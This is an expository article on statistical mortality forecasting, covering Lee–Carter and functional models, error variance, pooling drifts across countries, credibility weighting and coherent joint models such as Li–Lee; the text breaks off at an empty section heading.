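# Forecasting mortality for many countries jointly or one at a time: effects on forecast variance and long-range accuracy

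## Mortality curves and single-country forecasts

Mortality forecasters estimate future death rates at each age of a population. Governments need the results to plan pensions and health care, and insurers need them to price annuities, which pay out for as long as the holder lives. Most forecasters extrapolate, fitting a statistical model to past death rates and continuing the trend. Booth and Tickle, in *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*, compare extrapolation with expert judgement and with explaining deaths through known causes such as smoking. These two methods are less common because explanation works for only some causes of death and experts have repeatedly underestimated how much death rates would fall.

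Forecasters can extrapolate mortality for each country separately, or fit many countries in one model so that each country's forecast also uses the others' data. The single-country approach is older, and researchers still use it as the benchmark for joint models.

### Death rates by age

The central death rate at age x in year t, written m(x,t), is deaths divided by person-years lived at that age in that year. Someone who spends the whole year aged 70 adds one person-year to the denominator, and someone who turns 71 or dies halfway through the year adds half.

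The mortality curve is the logarithm of this rate as a function of age, for one population in one year. Taking logarithms puts very small and very large rates on one scale and ensures that forecast rates are never negative. The rates below come from the United States figures in *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a US Social Security Administration working paper, and are converted here from logarithms.

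| Age | Deaths per 100,000 person-years, 1959 | Same, 2002 | Log rate, 2002 | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,728 | 700 | −4.96 | 74% |
| 5–9 | 49 | 15 | −8.80 | 69% |
| 20–24 | 125 | 95 | −6.96 | 24% |
| 60–64 | 2,089 | 1,193 | −4.43 | 43% |
| 80–84 | 11,085 | 7,111 | −2.64 | 36% |

In the column of logarithms, the 2002 curve starts fairly high in infancy and drops to its lowest point at ages 5 to 9. It jumps in the late teens, largely because of road deaths, and stays nearly flat through the twenties. From the late thirties to the early eighties it rises in an almost straight line, with the death rate doubling about every eight years. Most countries' curves have this shape, so a model with few parameters can describe them. Forecasting is difficult because, as the last column shows, rates fell at every age but three times as far in infancy as in the early twenties.

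Nearly all research on joint forecasting takes its rates from the Human Mortality Database, a free collection of death rates and life tables. The database admits only populations with virtually complete death registration and census data, so its members are mostly wealthy and industrialised. It currently lists 41 countries and areas: most of Europe (including Russia, Ukraine and Belarus), the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Israel and Chile. It includes no African country. The newest member, Hong Kong, joined in 2019, according to the database's change log.

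The series differ greatly in length. Sweden's begins in 1751, the United States' in 1933 and the Republic of Korea's in 2003, while Russia's ends in 2014. Countries with short records may have the most to gain from their neighbours' data, but researchers usually drop them so that all series cover the same years. *Clustering and Forecasting Multiple Functional Time Series* (Tang, Shang and Yang, 2022), for example, covers only the 32 countries with sufficient data for 1960 to 2010. Published comparisons of joint and single-country models therefore come mainly from rich countries with decades of good records.

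### The Lee–Carter model

Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published the standard single-country model in 1992. For one population,

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + ε(x,t)

Here a(x) is the average log death rate at age x over all the years of data, which gives the typical shape of the mortality curve. The index k(t) tracks the general level of mortality with one number per year. The coefficient b(x) measures how much the log rate at age x changes when the index changes; in the American data above it would be large for infants and small for people in their early twenties. The error ε(x,t) is the part of the log rate that the other terms don't explain.

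To estimate the model, a forecaster arranges the log rates in a matrix with one row per age and one column per year, and subtracts from each row its average, a(x). The forecaster then applies a singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes a matrix as a sum of layers, ordered from largest to smallest. Each layer is one pattern over ages multiplied by one pattern over years. Lee and Carter keep only the first layer, which is the best single-layer approximation by least squares. Its age pattern gives b(x) and its time pattern gives k(t). Doubling every b(x) and halving every k(t) would leave the fit unchanged, so Lee and Carter require the b(x) to add up to one. They also require the k(t) to add up to zero.

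On the log scale, the low death rates of children have as much weight as the high rates of the old, so the fitted model does not reproduce the actual number of deaths. Lee and Carter correct this by holding a(x) and b(x) fixed and adjusting k(t) for each year until the total matches.

Only k(t) now needs a forecast, and Lee and Carter treat it as a random walk with drift, a series that changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

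k(t) = k(t−1) + d + e(t)

The constant d is the drift, and e(t) is a shock with mean zero. Jarner and Dengsøe, in *Uncertainty and coherence of mortality projections*, give the usual estimate of d, the average of the yearly changes in k. The values for the intermediate years cancel, so the estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. A bad influenza winter at either end of the data can therefore change the slope of the whole forecast.

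For a forecast origin T and a horizon of h years, the central forecast is k(T) + hd. Future shocks average out of that central forecast but pile up in its error, which grows with the horizon. Putting the forecast index back into the first equation gives the forecast curve:

log m(x,T+h) = a(x) + b(x)[k(T) + hd]

Forecast log mortality at each age therefore follows a straight line with slope b(x)d. Lee and Timothy Miller later noticed that these lines start in slightly the wrong place, because the fitted curve for the last year differs from the observed one. *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy* (Shang, Booth and Hyndman, 2011) puts the gap at 0.6 years of life expectancy. Starting the forecast from the observed rates corrects it.

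Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, show that Lee–Carter is a special case of a simpler model, a random walk with drift for the log rates themselves. They prove that because both models extend the log rates in straight lines with different slopes, the forecast curve across ages must eventually become less smooth and depart from any realistic shape. In the United States, for example, the log rate fell between 1959 and 2002 by about 0.032 a year for infants and by about 0.0065 a year at ages 20 to 24. If both trends continued, young adults would be dying at a higher rate than infants some 80 years after 2002.

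Slopes can also change. Lee and Miller found one age pattern of decline in the United States for 1900 to 1949 and another for 1950 to 1995, and many forecasters now discard data from before 1950. This can leave too little data for long forecasts. Booth and Tickle cite advice from Juha Alho and Bruce Spencer that a series should be longer than the forecast horizon, preferably two or three times as long. By that preferred standard, a 30-year forecast needs 60 to 90 years of data, but a series that starts in 1950 has at most about 75.

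### The functional time series model

Hyndman and Ullah (2007) generalised Lee–Carter by treating each year's mortality curve as a smooth function of age. The data for one country therefore become a functional time series, a sequence of yearly curves.

Hyndman and Ullah smooth the curves first, since observed rates are noisy wherever deaths are few. A country with 20,000 children of a given age and a true death rate of 15 per 100,000 should expect three deaths a year. If deaths follow the usual Poisson distribution, the count has a standard deviation of about 1.7, more than half the expected number. Jarner and Dengsøe distinguish this noise, which shrinks as the population grows, from movements in the underlying rate, which affect large populations too. Hyndman and Ullah remove much of the noise by fitting penalised regression splines (flexible curves with a penalty for wiggliness), and they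 let the amount of noise differ by age and year.

They then split the smoothed curve f(x,t) into several components where Lee and Carter keep one:

f(x,t) = a(x) + b₁(x)k₁(t) + b₂(x)k₂(t) + … + b_J(x)k_J(t) + e(x,t)

The functions b₁, b₂ and so on are principal components, the age patterns that account for the most variation between years, in descending order. The numbers k₁(t), k₂(t) and so on are the scores on them for year t. The first component usually captures the same changes as Lee–Carter's single term, and the later ones capture changes that it cannot, such as young adults' death rates rising while everyone else's fall. Shang and colleagues use six components, which they expect to be more than the data require.

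Finally, the scores on different components are uncorrelated, so a forecaster can extrapolate each series separately. This can be done with a random walk or a more flexible method such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight. Multiplying the forecast scores by their components and adding a(x) produces the forecast curve.

Two refinements deal with unusual and outdated years. A robust version gives zero weight to outlying years, such as those with wars or epidemics. A weighted version gives older years geometrically less weight. With a decay of 5 percent a year, a curve from 20 years ago counts about a third as much as the latest. Shang and colleagues compared ten single-country methods on men and women in 14 countries and found the weighted version the most accurate for death rates. However, they tested forecasts only one year ahead, which is weak evidence about accuracy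 over several decades.

Tang and colleagues call the Hyndman–Ullah model "univariate", which can mislead, since it covers about a hundred ages at once. In the literature on joint models the word refers to the number of populations: a univariate model uses one country's curves and no others. (The Social Security Administration paper uses the same word for models that treat each age separately.)

The rival approach fits many countries together and shares some parameters among them. In the best-known version, Nan Li and Ronald Lee add a term b(x)k(t), the same for every country, to each country's Lee–Carter equation. *Clustering Country-Level All-Cause Mortality Data* (De Araújo, Gormley and Murphy, 2025) gives both this version and the original. One motive for fitting countries together is coherence, which requires that forecasts for related countries not drift apart without limit. Another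 is accuracy, though only testing can show whether joint fitting improves it.

### Testing a forecast against years it has not seen

A close fit to past data is poor evidence that a model forecasts well, and Booth and Tickle warn against using it to choose between long-range models. Researchers instead fit the model to all but the last years of data, then compare its forecasts with those remaining years, called the holdout.

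Results from a single forecast origin depend on the year chosen, so most researchers use an expanding window. Tang and colleagues' data run from 1960 to 2010. With a ten-year holdout, the researcher first fits the model to 1960 to 2000 and forecasts 2001 to 2010, then adds 2001, refits the model and forecasts 2002 to 2010, and continues until only 2010 is left to forecast.

The usual score is the root mean square forecast error, or RMSFE, worked out separately for each horizon. With N years of data, n years in the first fit and A ages,

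RMSFE(h) = √{ Σ [y(x,s+h) − ŷ(x,s+h)]² / [A(N − n − h + 1)] }

where y is the observed value, ŷ is the forecast made h years earlier, and the sum runs over all ages x and all forecast origins s from n to N − h. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. A lower RMSFE is better.

The term N − n − h + 1 is the number of forecasts available at horizon h. In the example, N is 51 and n is 41, so the count is 11 − h and falls by one with each year added to the horizon.

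| Horizon | Forecast origins | Forecasts per country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2000 to 2009 | 10 |
| 5 years | 2000 to 2005 | 6 |
| 9 years | 2000 and 2001 | 2 |
| 10 years | 2000 | 1 |

A ten-year forecast must start in 2000, because any later start would need data from after 2010. Errors at neighbouring ages do not make up for having only one starting year, since they come from the same forecast and tend to move together. Even the two nine-year forecasts are nearly the same, because they share eight of the nine years of change they predict. Averaging over 32 countries reduces the effect of chance events peculiar to one country. But all 32 ten-year forecasts run from 2000 to 2010, so anything unusual about either year that many countries shared will affect the whole average. The evidence is therefore thinnest at long horizons, where joint models ought to help most.

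Longer holdout periods allow more tests of long-range forecasts, but still few at the longest horizons. The Social Security Administration paper tested Lee–Carter on 16 countries with forecasts from 1980 onwards. For the United States, this gave 23 one-year forecasts but only one 23-year forecast. Lee–Carter and a model that treated each age separately gave similar central forecasts, and both moderately overpredicted death rates, especially for people over 65.

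*A Validation Workflow for Mortality Forecasting* (Duerst, Schöley and Bohk-Ewald, 2023) goes further back in time. It fits Lee–Carter to rolling 30-year windows of data and forecasts women's life expectancy 20 years ahead in 24 countries. Forecasts starting from 1980 to 1997 were mostly accurate and showed little bias. Those starting around the middle of the twentieth century, when mortality was falling from high to low levels at a changing pace, were much worse and mostly underestimated life expectancy. Lee–Carter extends each country's past trend, so it cannot predict a change in that trend.

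## Why errors grow with the horizon, and which part pooling removes

A Lee–Carter forecast can miss because future years bring unpredictable shocks or because the forecaster misestimated the trend's slope. Both errors grow with the horizon, but the error from the slope grows faster, and it is the one that other countries' data can reduce.

### Future shocks and the estimated drift

Jarner and Dengsøe derive the size of both errors for the random walk with drift, k(t) = k(t−1) + d + e(t). They take the yearly shocks e(t) to be independent of one another, with variance σ². Number the years of data from 0 to T, so that T is both the forecast origin and the number of yearly changes from which the forecaster estimates the drift. The index h years after the origin will be

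k(T+h) = k(T) + hd + e(T+1) + … + e(T+h)

The forecaster does not know d and uses an estimate d̂, so the forecast is k(T) + hd̂ and the error is

h(d − d̂) + e(T+1) + … + e(T+h)

The h future shocks each have variance σ², and together they contribute hσ². The estimate d̂ is the average of T past changes, so its variance is σ²/T. The forecast multiplies the mistake in d̂ by h, which multiplies its variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

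V(h) = hσ² + h²σ²/T = hσ²(1 + h/T)

We call hσ² the shock term and h²σ²/T the drift term. Multiplying V(h) by b(x)² gives the variance of a forecast log death rate at age x. This scales both terms equally, so their ratio is the same at every age. Jarner and Dengsøe leave out measurement error and the uncertainty in σ², which they expect to matter little.

The shock term grows in proportion to h and the drift term in proportion to h², so the drift term eventually dominates. It becomes the larger of the two when the horizon exceeds the length of the record. With 40 years of data, the drift term makes up 2 percent of the variance at a horizon of one year, 20 percent at 10 years and 43 percent at 30 years. Booth and Tickle cite advice to use two or three times as many years of data as years of forecast, which would keep the drift term to between a quarter and a third of the variance.

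Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the same formula for economic series but note that the variance grows with the square of the horizon only while T stays fixed. If forecasters always had three years of data for each year of horizon, h/T would stay at one third and the variance would grow linearly. Mortality forecasters can seldom extend their data this way, since many use only data from 1950 onwards.

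### Averaging the drift over several countries

Suppose a forecaster has T years of data for each of N countries and gives them all the average of their N estimated drifts. Assume also that the countries share the same σ² and the same b(x), which puts their indices on one scale. The result below is derived from these assumptions and is not a finding about real countries.

If the countries' shocks were independent, averaging would cut the variance of the estimated drift from σ²/T to σ²/(NT). But some shocks, such as a severe influenza season, hit many countries in the same year. Let ρ be the correlation between two countries' shocks in one year. The variance of the average then contains N variances of σ²/T and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ²/T, all divided by N², which comes to

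σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]/T

However many countries the forecaster adds, this cannot fall below ρσ²/T, because averaging does not remove noise that every country shares.

The countries' true drifts may also differ. Let τ² be the variance of the true drifts around the mean of the population from which the countries come. The average drift is then wrong for any particular country, even with endless data. The gap between one country's drift and the average of all N, itself included, has variance τ²(1−1/N). The forecast multiplies this gap by h as well, so the full variance is

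V_pooled(h) = hσ² + h²σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]/T + h²τ²(1−1/N)

Subtracting this from the single-country variance gives the gain from pooling:

V(h) − V_pooled(h) = h²(1−1/N)[(1−ρ)σ²/T − τ²]

The factors in front of the square bracket are positive, so pooling reduces the expected squared error only if

τ² < (1−ρ)σ²/T

The left side of the condition is the true variation between countries that pooling ignores, and the right side is the part of the noise in a country's own estimated drift that the other countries do not share. The horizon does not appear in the condition, so countries that are too different to pool for a ten-year forecast are also too different to pool for a one-year or fifty-year forecast. The horizon affects only the size of the gain or loss from pooling, which becomes a hundred times as large when the horizon is ten times as long.

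The table gives the variances for σ = 1, T = 40 and N = 20. The last row uses partial pooling, which mixes the country's own drift with the average.

| Drift used in the forecast | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's own | 1.025 | 12.5 | 52.5 |
| Average of 20 countries; ρ = 0, τ = 0 | 1.001 | 10.1 | 31.1 |
| Average of 20 countries; ρ = 0.5, τ = 0 | 1.013 | 11.3 | 41.8 |
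| Average of 20 countries; ρ = 0, τ = 0.2 | 1.039 | 13.9 | 65.3 |
| Partial pooling; ρ = 0, τ = 0.2 | 1.016 | 11.6 | 44.3 |

With independent shocks and identical true drifts, pooling removes 41 percent of the forecast variance at 30 years. Of the remaining 31.1, 30 comes from the shocks, and a better estimate of the drift can't reduce it. Correlated shocks halve the gain from pooling. If the true drifts differ across countries with τ = 0.2, forecasting each country separately is more accurate.

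Researchers usually report root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), which is on the scale of the square root of these figures, so the improvements look smaller in their tables. In the most favourable case, the square root falls by 1 percent at one year, 10 percent at ten years and 23 percent at thirty. A one-year-ahead comparison could therefore easily fail to show a difference that would matter a good deal in a pension forecast.

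### How similar the countries must be

For T = 40 and independent shocks, the threshold is τ² = 0.025, or τ of about 0.16, so the standard deviation of the true drifts must be less than about a sixth of a typical yearly shock. With ρ = 0.5, it must be less than about a ninth.

A longer record makes the condition stricter, because each country can then estimate its own drift well. With 20 years of data, τ can be as large as 0.22, but with 80 years it can be no more than 0.11. Countries with short records, such as the Republic of Korea, therefore have the most to gain from pooling.

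Most of the possible gain from pooling comes from the first few countries, because the factor (1−1/N) is 0.5 for two countries, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. With independent shocks, five countries with τ = 0.1 give a 30-year variance of 41.7, compared with 65.3 for twenty countries with τ = 0.2. This supports sorting countries into similar groups before pooling, as De Araújo and colleagues recommend.

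All these variances are averages over countries, so pooling can make forecasts worse for some countries even when the group satisfies the condition. For example, a large group with τ = 0.1 and independent shocks is well inside the threshold. But a country in that group whose true drift lies 0.2 from the group mean has an expected squared error at 30 years of about 66 if it uses the group's drift, compared with 52.5 if it uses its own. Countries close to the mean gain enough to offset this loss in the average.

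A forecaster cannot observe τ² directly, because the estimated drifts differ partly by chance. On average, their variance across countries is τ² + (1−ρ)σ²/T. The two terms are equal at the threshold, so pooling helps if the variance of the estimated drifts is less than twice what noise alone would produce. This test is imprecise with only 20 countries. If the drifts and shocks are normally distributed and the shocks are independent, the observed variance has a standard error of about a third of its expected value. A group similar enough to pool and one somewhat too mixed can therefore easily give the same observed variance.

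### Shocks that reverse

The derivation depends heavily on σ², which determines both the shock term and the drift term. Forecasters estimate σ² from year-to-year changes. Jarner and Dengsøe illustrate the problem this can cause with death rates for women aged 60 and 70 in Denmark and the United States. The Danish rates fluctuate from year to year, while the American rates fall smoothly, so separate Lee–Carter models give Denmark much wider prediction intervals. But the two countries' rates started and ended the period at almost the same level, and Jarner and Dengsøe think it very unlikely that the rates will ever be as far apart as the Danish intervals allow.

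In a random walk, every shock is permanent. But if a bad year in Denmark tends to be followed by a good one, the yearly changes are large while the long-run path is much steadier than σ² implies.

Clements and Hendry consider an extreme case in which a forecaster applies the random walk to a series that fluctuates around a fixed straight line. Since the deviations do not accumulate, the first and last observations give a far more precise estimate of the slope than the usual formula suggests. In their simulations with 100 observations and growth of 2.5 percent per period, the formula gave the estimated growth rate a standard error of 0.71 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by 0.07 points.

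By their result, a series of this kind with T = 40 and yearly changes of variance 1 would have an error variance of 2.3 at 30 years, compared with 52.5 for V(h) in the table, so pooling would have almost nothing to remove. The opposite mistake is just as bad. When Clements and Hendry fitted a fixed straight line to a true random walk, the formula gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51.

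Real mortality indices probably lie between these cases, with some shocks that last and some that fade. If so, the table overstates the benefit of pooling, most of all for countries with jagged records like Denmark's. The Danish example is also one reason to use models that keep each country's deviation from a common trend within bounds.

### Partial pooling

A forecaster need not choose between a country's own drift and the group's. The gap between the two estimates is partly a true difference, with variance τ², and partly noise peculiar to the country, with variance (1−ρ)σ²/T. If the group mean is well estimated, the best guess at the true difference is the observed gap multiplied by the true share of its variance:

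w = τ² / [τ² + (1−ρ)σ²/T]

The forecaster then uses a weighted average, with weight w on the country's own drift and 1−w on the group's. If all countries have the same true drift, w is zero and pooling is complete. Otherwise, w approaches one as the record lengthens. At the threshold where full pooling and separate estimation do equally well, w is one half.

In the case where full pooling raised the variance, with τ = 0.2 and ρ = 0, the weight w is 0.04/0.065, or 0.62. Partial pooling with this weight gives a 30-year variance of 44.3, compared with 52.5 for separate estimation and 65.3 for full pooling. With the right weight, partial pooling is on average at least as good as either extreme.

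The weight depends on τ², which can be estimated only roughly from 20 countries, but a moderate error has little effect on the forecast variance. If the observed variance of the drifts is one standard error too low or too high, the calculated weight is 0.43 or 0.71, and the 30-year variance rises to about 46 or 45, still well below 52.5. Errors in σ² or ρ would make the forecasts worse, as would a few countries with very unusual drifts, which a single τ² describes badly.

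This weight does not change with the horizon, because the derivation assumes that each country's true drift is constant. Some models let the drift change. In *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)* (2026), a country's forecast drift starts from its own recent value and moves each year towards a target drift from a hierarchical model that estimates the countries' drifts together. A damping factor below one sets the speed. With a factor of 0.95, for instance, 60 percent of the original gap between the recent and target drifts remains after 10 years and 21 percent after 30. The standard form of this model pulls the drift towards zero, so forecast death rates would eventually stop falling.

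When a country's mortality is improving unusually slowly, a constant true drift implies that the part of the slowness that is not noise will continue indefinitely. If the drift instead changes over time, the country returns to the group's pace, and its recent record matters less at longer horizons. A few decades of the country's own data may not be enough to tell which is the case.

### Evidence from house prices and inflation

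Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026) study the same trade-off for other kinds of data, such as cities or price series, in *Forecasting with panel data*. They compare forecasts from a separate regression for each unit with forecasts from one pooled regression. When there are many units, the individual forecasts have an estimation error that shrinks as the records lengthen, while the pooled forecasts have an error from differences between units that remains however much data there is. If each regression has only a constant, as in a random walk with drift, the comparison reduces to τ² against σ²/T, the threshold above with ρ = 0. Their analysis excludes strong correlation between units, so it does not test the part of the condition that involves ρ.

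The paper also studies two compromises. A forecast combination takes a weighted average of the individual and pooled forecasts. Empirical Bayes pulls each unit's regression coefficients towards the average across units, by an amount that depends on the spread and noise of the estimates. The paper's version measures that spread without subtracting the noise, so it favours the individual estimates. In the example with 20 countries, identical drifts and independent shocks, it would put a weight of about one half on a country's own drift, when the right weight is zero. The 30-year forecast variance would be about 36, compared with 31.1 under full pooling and 52.5 with no pooling.

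Pesaran and colleagues simulated 100 units and compared pooled forecasts with forecasts from individual regressions. For predictors one standard deviation from their averages, when only the constants differed between units, pooling cut the average squared error by about a quarter with 20 observations per unit but raised it by 7 percent with 100. When the slopes also differed strongly, pooling raised the error by 5 percent with 20 observations and by 57 percent with 100. Empirical Bayes reduced the error in all four cases, by between less than 1 percent and 20 percent. Individual regressions have their smallest estimation error when predictors are at their averages, but even there the errors of the pooled forecasts ranged from 18 percent lower to 1 percent higher.

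They then tested the methods on two sets of real data. The first covers quarterly changes in real house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, with forecasts from 1991 to 2023. The second covers monthly inflation in up to 187 components of the US consumer price index, with forecasts from 1973 to 2022. In both, they fitted each model to the latest 60 observations and forecast one period ahead. The table compares the methods with individual regressions. The "worst" columns give the share of series in which a method had the largest error of the eight methods.

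| Method | House prices: squared error | Areas improved | Worst in | Inflation: squared error | Series improved | Worst in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | – | – | 57% | – | – | 44% |
| Pooled | −8% | 61% | 16% | −12% | 44% | 40% |
| Empirical Bayes | −10% | 94% | 0.3% | −11% | 98% | 0% |
| Combination of individual and pooled | −8% | 94% | 0% | −7% | 73% | 0% |

In the inflation data, pooling had the largest average gain of the methods in the table, but it made the forecast worse for more than half of the series. A few large improvements outweighed these losses. Pesaran and colleagues tested whether the forecasts for each series differed significantly from those of the individual regression. Pooling was significantly better for 35 series and significantly worse for 60, while empirical Bayes was better for 134 and worse for none. For house prices, pooling was significantly better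 in 60 areas and worse in 6, and empirical Bayes was better in 209 and worse in 2.

These are not mortality data, and forecasts one quarter or one month ahead give no direct evidence about forecasts decades ahead. The regressions also contain predictors, and the benefit of pooling depended on their values. When house-price predictors were close to their averages, pooled forecasts had a squared error 16 percent higher than individual ones. This complication does not apply to a random walk with drift, which has no predictors. More generally, the evidence does support using partial pooling to protect individual units from losses under full pooling that an average across units can conceal. This matters to a national forecaster, who cares about one unit.

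### Credibility weights for small populations

Actuaries have long used a form of partial pooling called credibility theory. To price insurance for a small group of customers, they take a weighted average of the group's claims and those of the whole portfolio, giving the group's claims more weight when the group is larger. Lindholm and Pittarello (2026), in *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory*, apply this to small groups within a country. They start with a national forecast, which they take to be reliable, and assume that each small group's death rate at a given age is a fixed multiple of the national rate.

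Let R be the group's recorded deaths at that age divided by the number it would have had at national rates. Lindholm and Pittarello's forecast for the group is the national forecast multiplied by

1 + z(R − 1), where z = M / (M + 1/V)

Here M is the number of deaths expected at national rates over the whole record, and V is the variance of the true multiple. The weight z has the same form as w above, except that 1/M, the noise in R, replaces the noise in the estimated drift. If V is 0.0625, true multiples typically differ from one by about 25 percent, and a group with 16 expected deaths gets a weight of one half. A group with 10 expected deaths and 14 actual ones has a raw multiple of 1.4 and a weight of 0.38, so its forecast is 15 percent above the national rate.

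To test the method, Lindholm and Pittarello simulated three groups from Italian death rates for 1872 to 2021. Each birth cohort had 5,000 people in the first group, 500 in the second and 94,500 in the third. The first group's odds of dying were 20 to 30 percent below the Italian figure and the second's 20 to 30 percent above it, while the third followed the national pattern. They compared four forecasts:

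- the credibility forecast
- the national forecast multiplied by the raw R
- a separate Lee–Carter model for each group
- the national Lee–Carter forecast, applied to every group unchanged

They made one-year-ahead forecasts for six successive years at ages 16 to 85 and repeated the exercise on 30 simulated data sets.

At young and middle ages, where deaths are few and z is small, the credibility forecast was about as accurate as the unchanged national one. In the first group it matched the raw multiple at older ages, where the raw multiple beat the national forecast. For the group with cohorts of 500, it moved gradually from the national forecast to the raw multiple as age increased. The raw multiple beat the separate Lee–Carter models at most ages, so even without weighting, borrowing the national trend was better than estimating one from a small group. For the largest group, all four methods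 were about equally accurate. Some of the separate models failed to converge, mostly in the smallest group, and Lindholm and Pittarello replaced them with the national forecast. This makes the separate approach look more accurate than it was in the cases where it performed worst.

The simulation also favoured the credibility method because the multiples were constant over time, whereas real groups can improve at different speeds. In the notation above, Lindholm and Pittarello pool levels of mortality and take τ² to be zero. Their results are good evidence that weighting works when a group has too few deaths for a clear estimate of its own level, but they do not show what happens when trends differ over 30 years.

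Other actuaries have used credibility for whole countries. *A multi-dimensional Bühlmann credibility approach to modeling multi-population mortality rates* (Tsai and Zhang, 2019) uses it to forecast several populations together. *Bühlmann Credibility-Based Approaches to Modeling Mortality Rates for Multiple Populations* (Tsai and Wu, 2020) builds credibility versions of four joint Lee–Carter models and fits them to men and women in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *A multivariate evolutionary credibility model for mortality improvement rates* (Schinzinger, Denuit and Christiansen, 2016) comes closest to pooling drifts. It models the yearly changes in several populations' death rates through correlated time factors and updates the estimates as each new year of data arrives.

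## Models that tie countries to a common trend

Even a small difference in drift between two countries will eventually open an implausible gap between their forecast death rates. To measure these gaps, Jarner and Dengsøe fitted a separate Lee–Carter model to women aged 20 to 100 in each of 18 industrialised countries, using data from 1950 onwards, and projected death rates to 2070. Each country's death rate at age 70 had previously stayed between about two thirds and three halves of the 18-country average. By 2070, 8 of the 18 projections were outside that range. Denmark had the highest projected rate, followed by the United States and the United Kingdom, while France, Spain and Japan had the lowest.

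The Lee–Carter formula makes this almost inevitable. Country i's forecast log death rate at age x changes by b_i(x)d_i each year, so the log of the ratio between two countries' forecasts changes by the difference between their slopes:

log[m_i(x,T+h)/m_j(x,T+h)] = log[m_i(x,T)/m_j(x,T)] + h[b_i(x)d_i − b_j(x)d_j]

When the forecast log death rates of two countries have different slopes, the ratio of their death rates tends towards zero or infinity. If one country's log rate falls by 0.01 a year more than the other's, the ratio of the second country's death rate to the first's grows by half in 41 years and by 82 percent in 60. Separate forecasts would diverge even if every country had the same true drift, because noise would make the estimated drifts differ.

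The usual remedy is a joint model with a common trend. The model gives all countries the same long-run slope and treats each country's departures from it as temporary.

### What coherence requires

Li and Lee (2005) introduced the idea of coherence. Formally, it requires that for any two countries i and j in the group and every age x,

m_i(x,T+h)/m_j(x,T+h) → R_ij(x) as h → ∞

where the m's are central forecasts and R_ij(x) is a finite positive constant. The constant can differ between ages and need not equal one. Forecasts in which one country's death rates settle at 20 percent above its neighbour's are coherent, so coherence does not mean that countries end up at the same level.

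The ratio definition does not limit how far actual death rates can fluctuate around the central forecasts. Shang (2016), in *Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations*, requires the expected squared gap between two populations' log mortality curves to stay below some finite bound. Two countries can satisfy the ratio definition but fail Shang's condition. For example, if their indices follow random walks with the same drift but different shocks, their central forecasts run parallel, which satisfies the ratio definition, but the gap between the indices is itself a random walk, whose variance grows without limit.

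### The Li–Lee model

Li and Lee's model adds one term to Lee–Carter:

log m_i(x,t) = B(x)K(t) + b_i(x)k_i(t) + a_i(x) + ε_i(x,t)

All countries share the common factor B(x)K(t). Each has its own average curve a_i(x) and its own country factor b_i(x)k_i(t), which describes how it deviates from the common trend. A forecaster estimates the terms in sequence:

1. For each country, average the log death rates at each age over time to get a_i(x).
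2. Combine the countries into one set of group death rates and fit an ordinary Lee–Carter model to them, which gives B(x) and K(t).
3. Subtract a_i(x) and B(x)K(t) from each country's log rates, and apply a singular value decomposition to what is left. The first layer gives b_i(x) and k_i(t).

Researchers carry out the second step in different ways. Arnold and Glushko (2023), in *Forecasting Cause-Specific Mortality Rates Using the Insights from the Cointegration Analysis*, describe fitting the model to the group's aggregate death rates, in which large countries count for more. *Managing Mortality and Aging Risks with a Time-Varying Lee–Carter Model* instead averages the log rates of its fifteen populations, which gives Denmark as much influence on the trend as the United States would have.

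The common index K(t) then follows a random walk with drift D, as in the single-country model. Each country index follows a first-order autoregression, a series that moves part of the way back to its mean every year:

k_i(t) = c_i + φ_i k_i(t−1) + e_i(t), with φ_i between −1 and 1

Its long-run mean is μ_i = c_i/(1−φ_i), and the forecast gap from that mean shrinks by the factor φ_i each year. The forecast for country i is therefore

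log m_i(x,T+h) = a_i(x) + B(x)[K(T) + hD] + b_i(x){μ_i + φ_i^h [k_i(T) − μ_i]}

When the forecaster subtracts country j's forecast from country i's, the term in hD cancels, because both countries have the same B(x) and the same D. The terms in φ^h die away. What remains is the constant

log R_ij(x) = a_i(x) − a_j(x) + b_i(x)μ_i − b_j(x)μ_j

so the forecasts are coherent. Sharing only the index or only the age pattern would not be enough. With a common K(t) but different age patterns, two countries' death rates at a given age would still fall at different speeds.

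Li and Lee assume that all countries have the same true long-run drift (τ² = 0 in the pooling argument). A country that has recently improved faster than the group keeps its lead at first but does not extend it indefinitely. How soon it returns to the group's pace depends on φ. With φ = 0.9, 35 percent of the current deviation remains after 10 years and 4 percent after 30. With φ = 0.98, 82 percent remains after 10 years and 55 percent after 30, so a forecast for the next few decades would show little return to the trend.

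The long-run ratio also depends on a country's average position in the past, which can produce odd forecasts. The country index sums to zero over the years of data, so its estimated mean is usually close to zero, and the model forecasts that each country will return to its average position relative to the group. Suppose a country's death rates moved steadily from 25 percent above the group's to 20 percent below, so that its average position is level with the group. If φ = 0.9, the model predicts that the country's 20 percent advantage will shrink to about 7 percent in ten years and 1 percent in thirty. This is a bad forecast if the country overtook the others for lasting reasons.

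To decide which countries belong in the group, Li and Lee proposed the explanation ratio, the share of the variation in a country's log rates that the model accounts for:

1 − Σ ε_i(x,t)² / Σ[log m_i(x,t) − a_i(x)]²

Both sums run over all ages and years, and ε_i(x,t) is the error that remains after the forecaster has fitted all the other terms. According to Arnold and Glushko, Li and Lee would admit a country if the ratio is "large enough" and deliberately left the threshold vague because other considerations can matter. For instance, a country that was not part of the group in the past might be expected to join its path later.

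The explanation ratio can be misleading because it counts the country factor as part of what the model explains. If a country drifted away from the group at a steady pace for fifty years, k_i(t) would trend steadily and b_i(x)k_i(t) would fit the drift almost perfectly. The ratio would be close to one, even though the forecast assumes that k_i(t) has no long-term trend. A high ratio therefore shows that the model fits the country's past well, but the forecaster still has to check k_i(t) for a trend.

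### The product-ratio method

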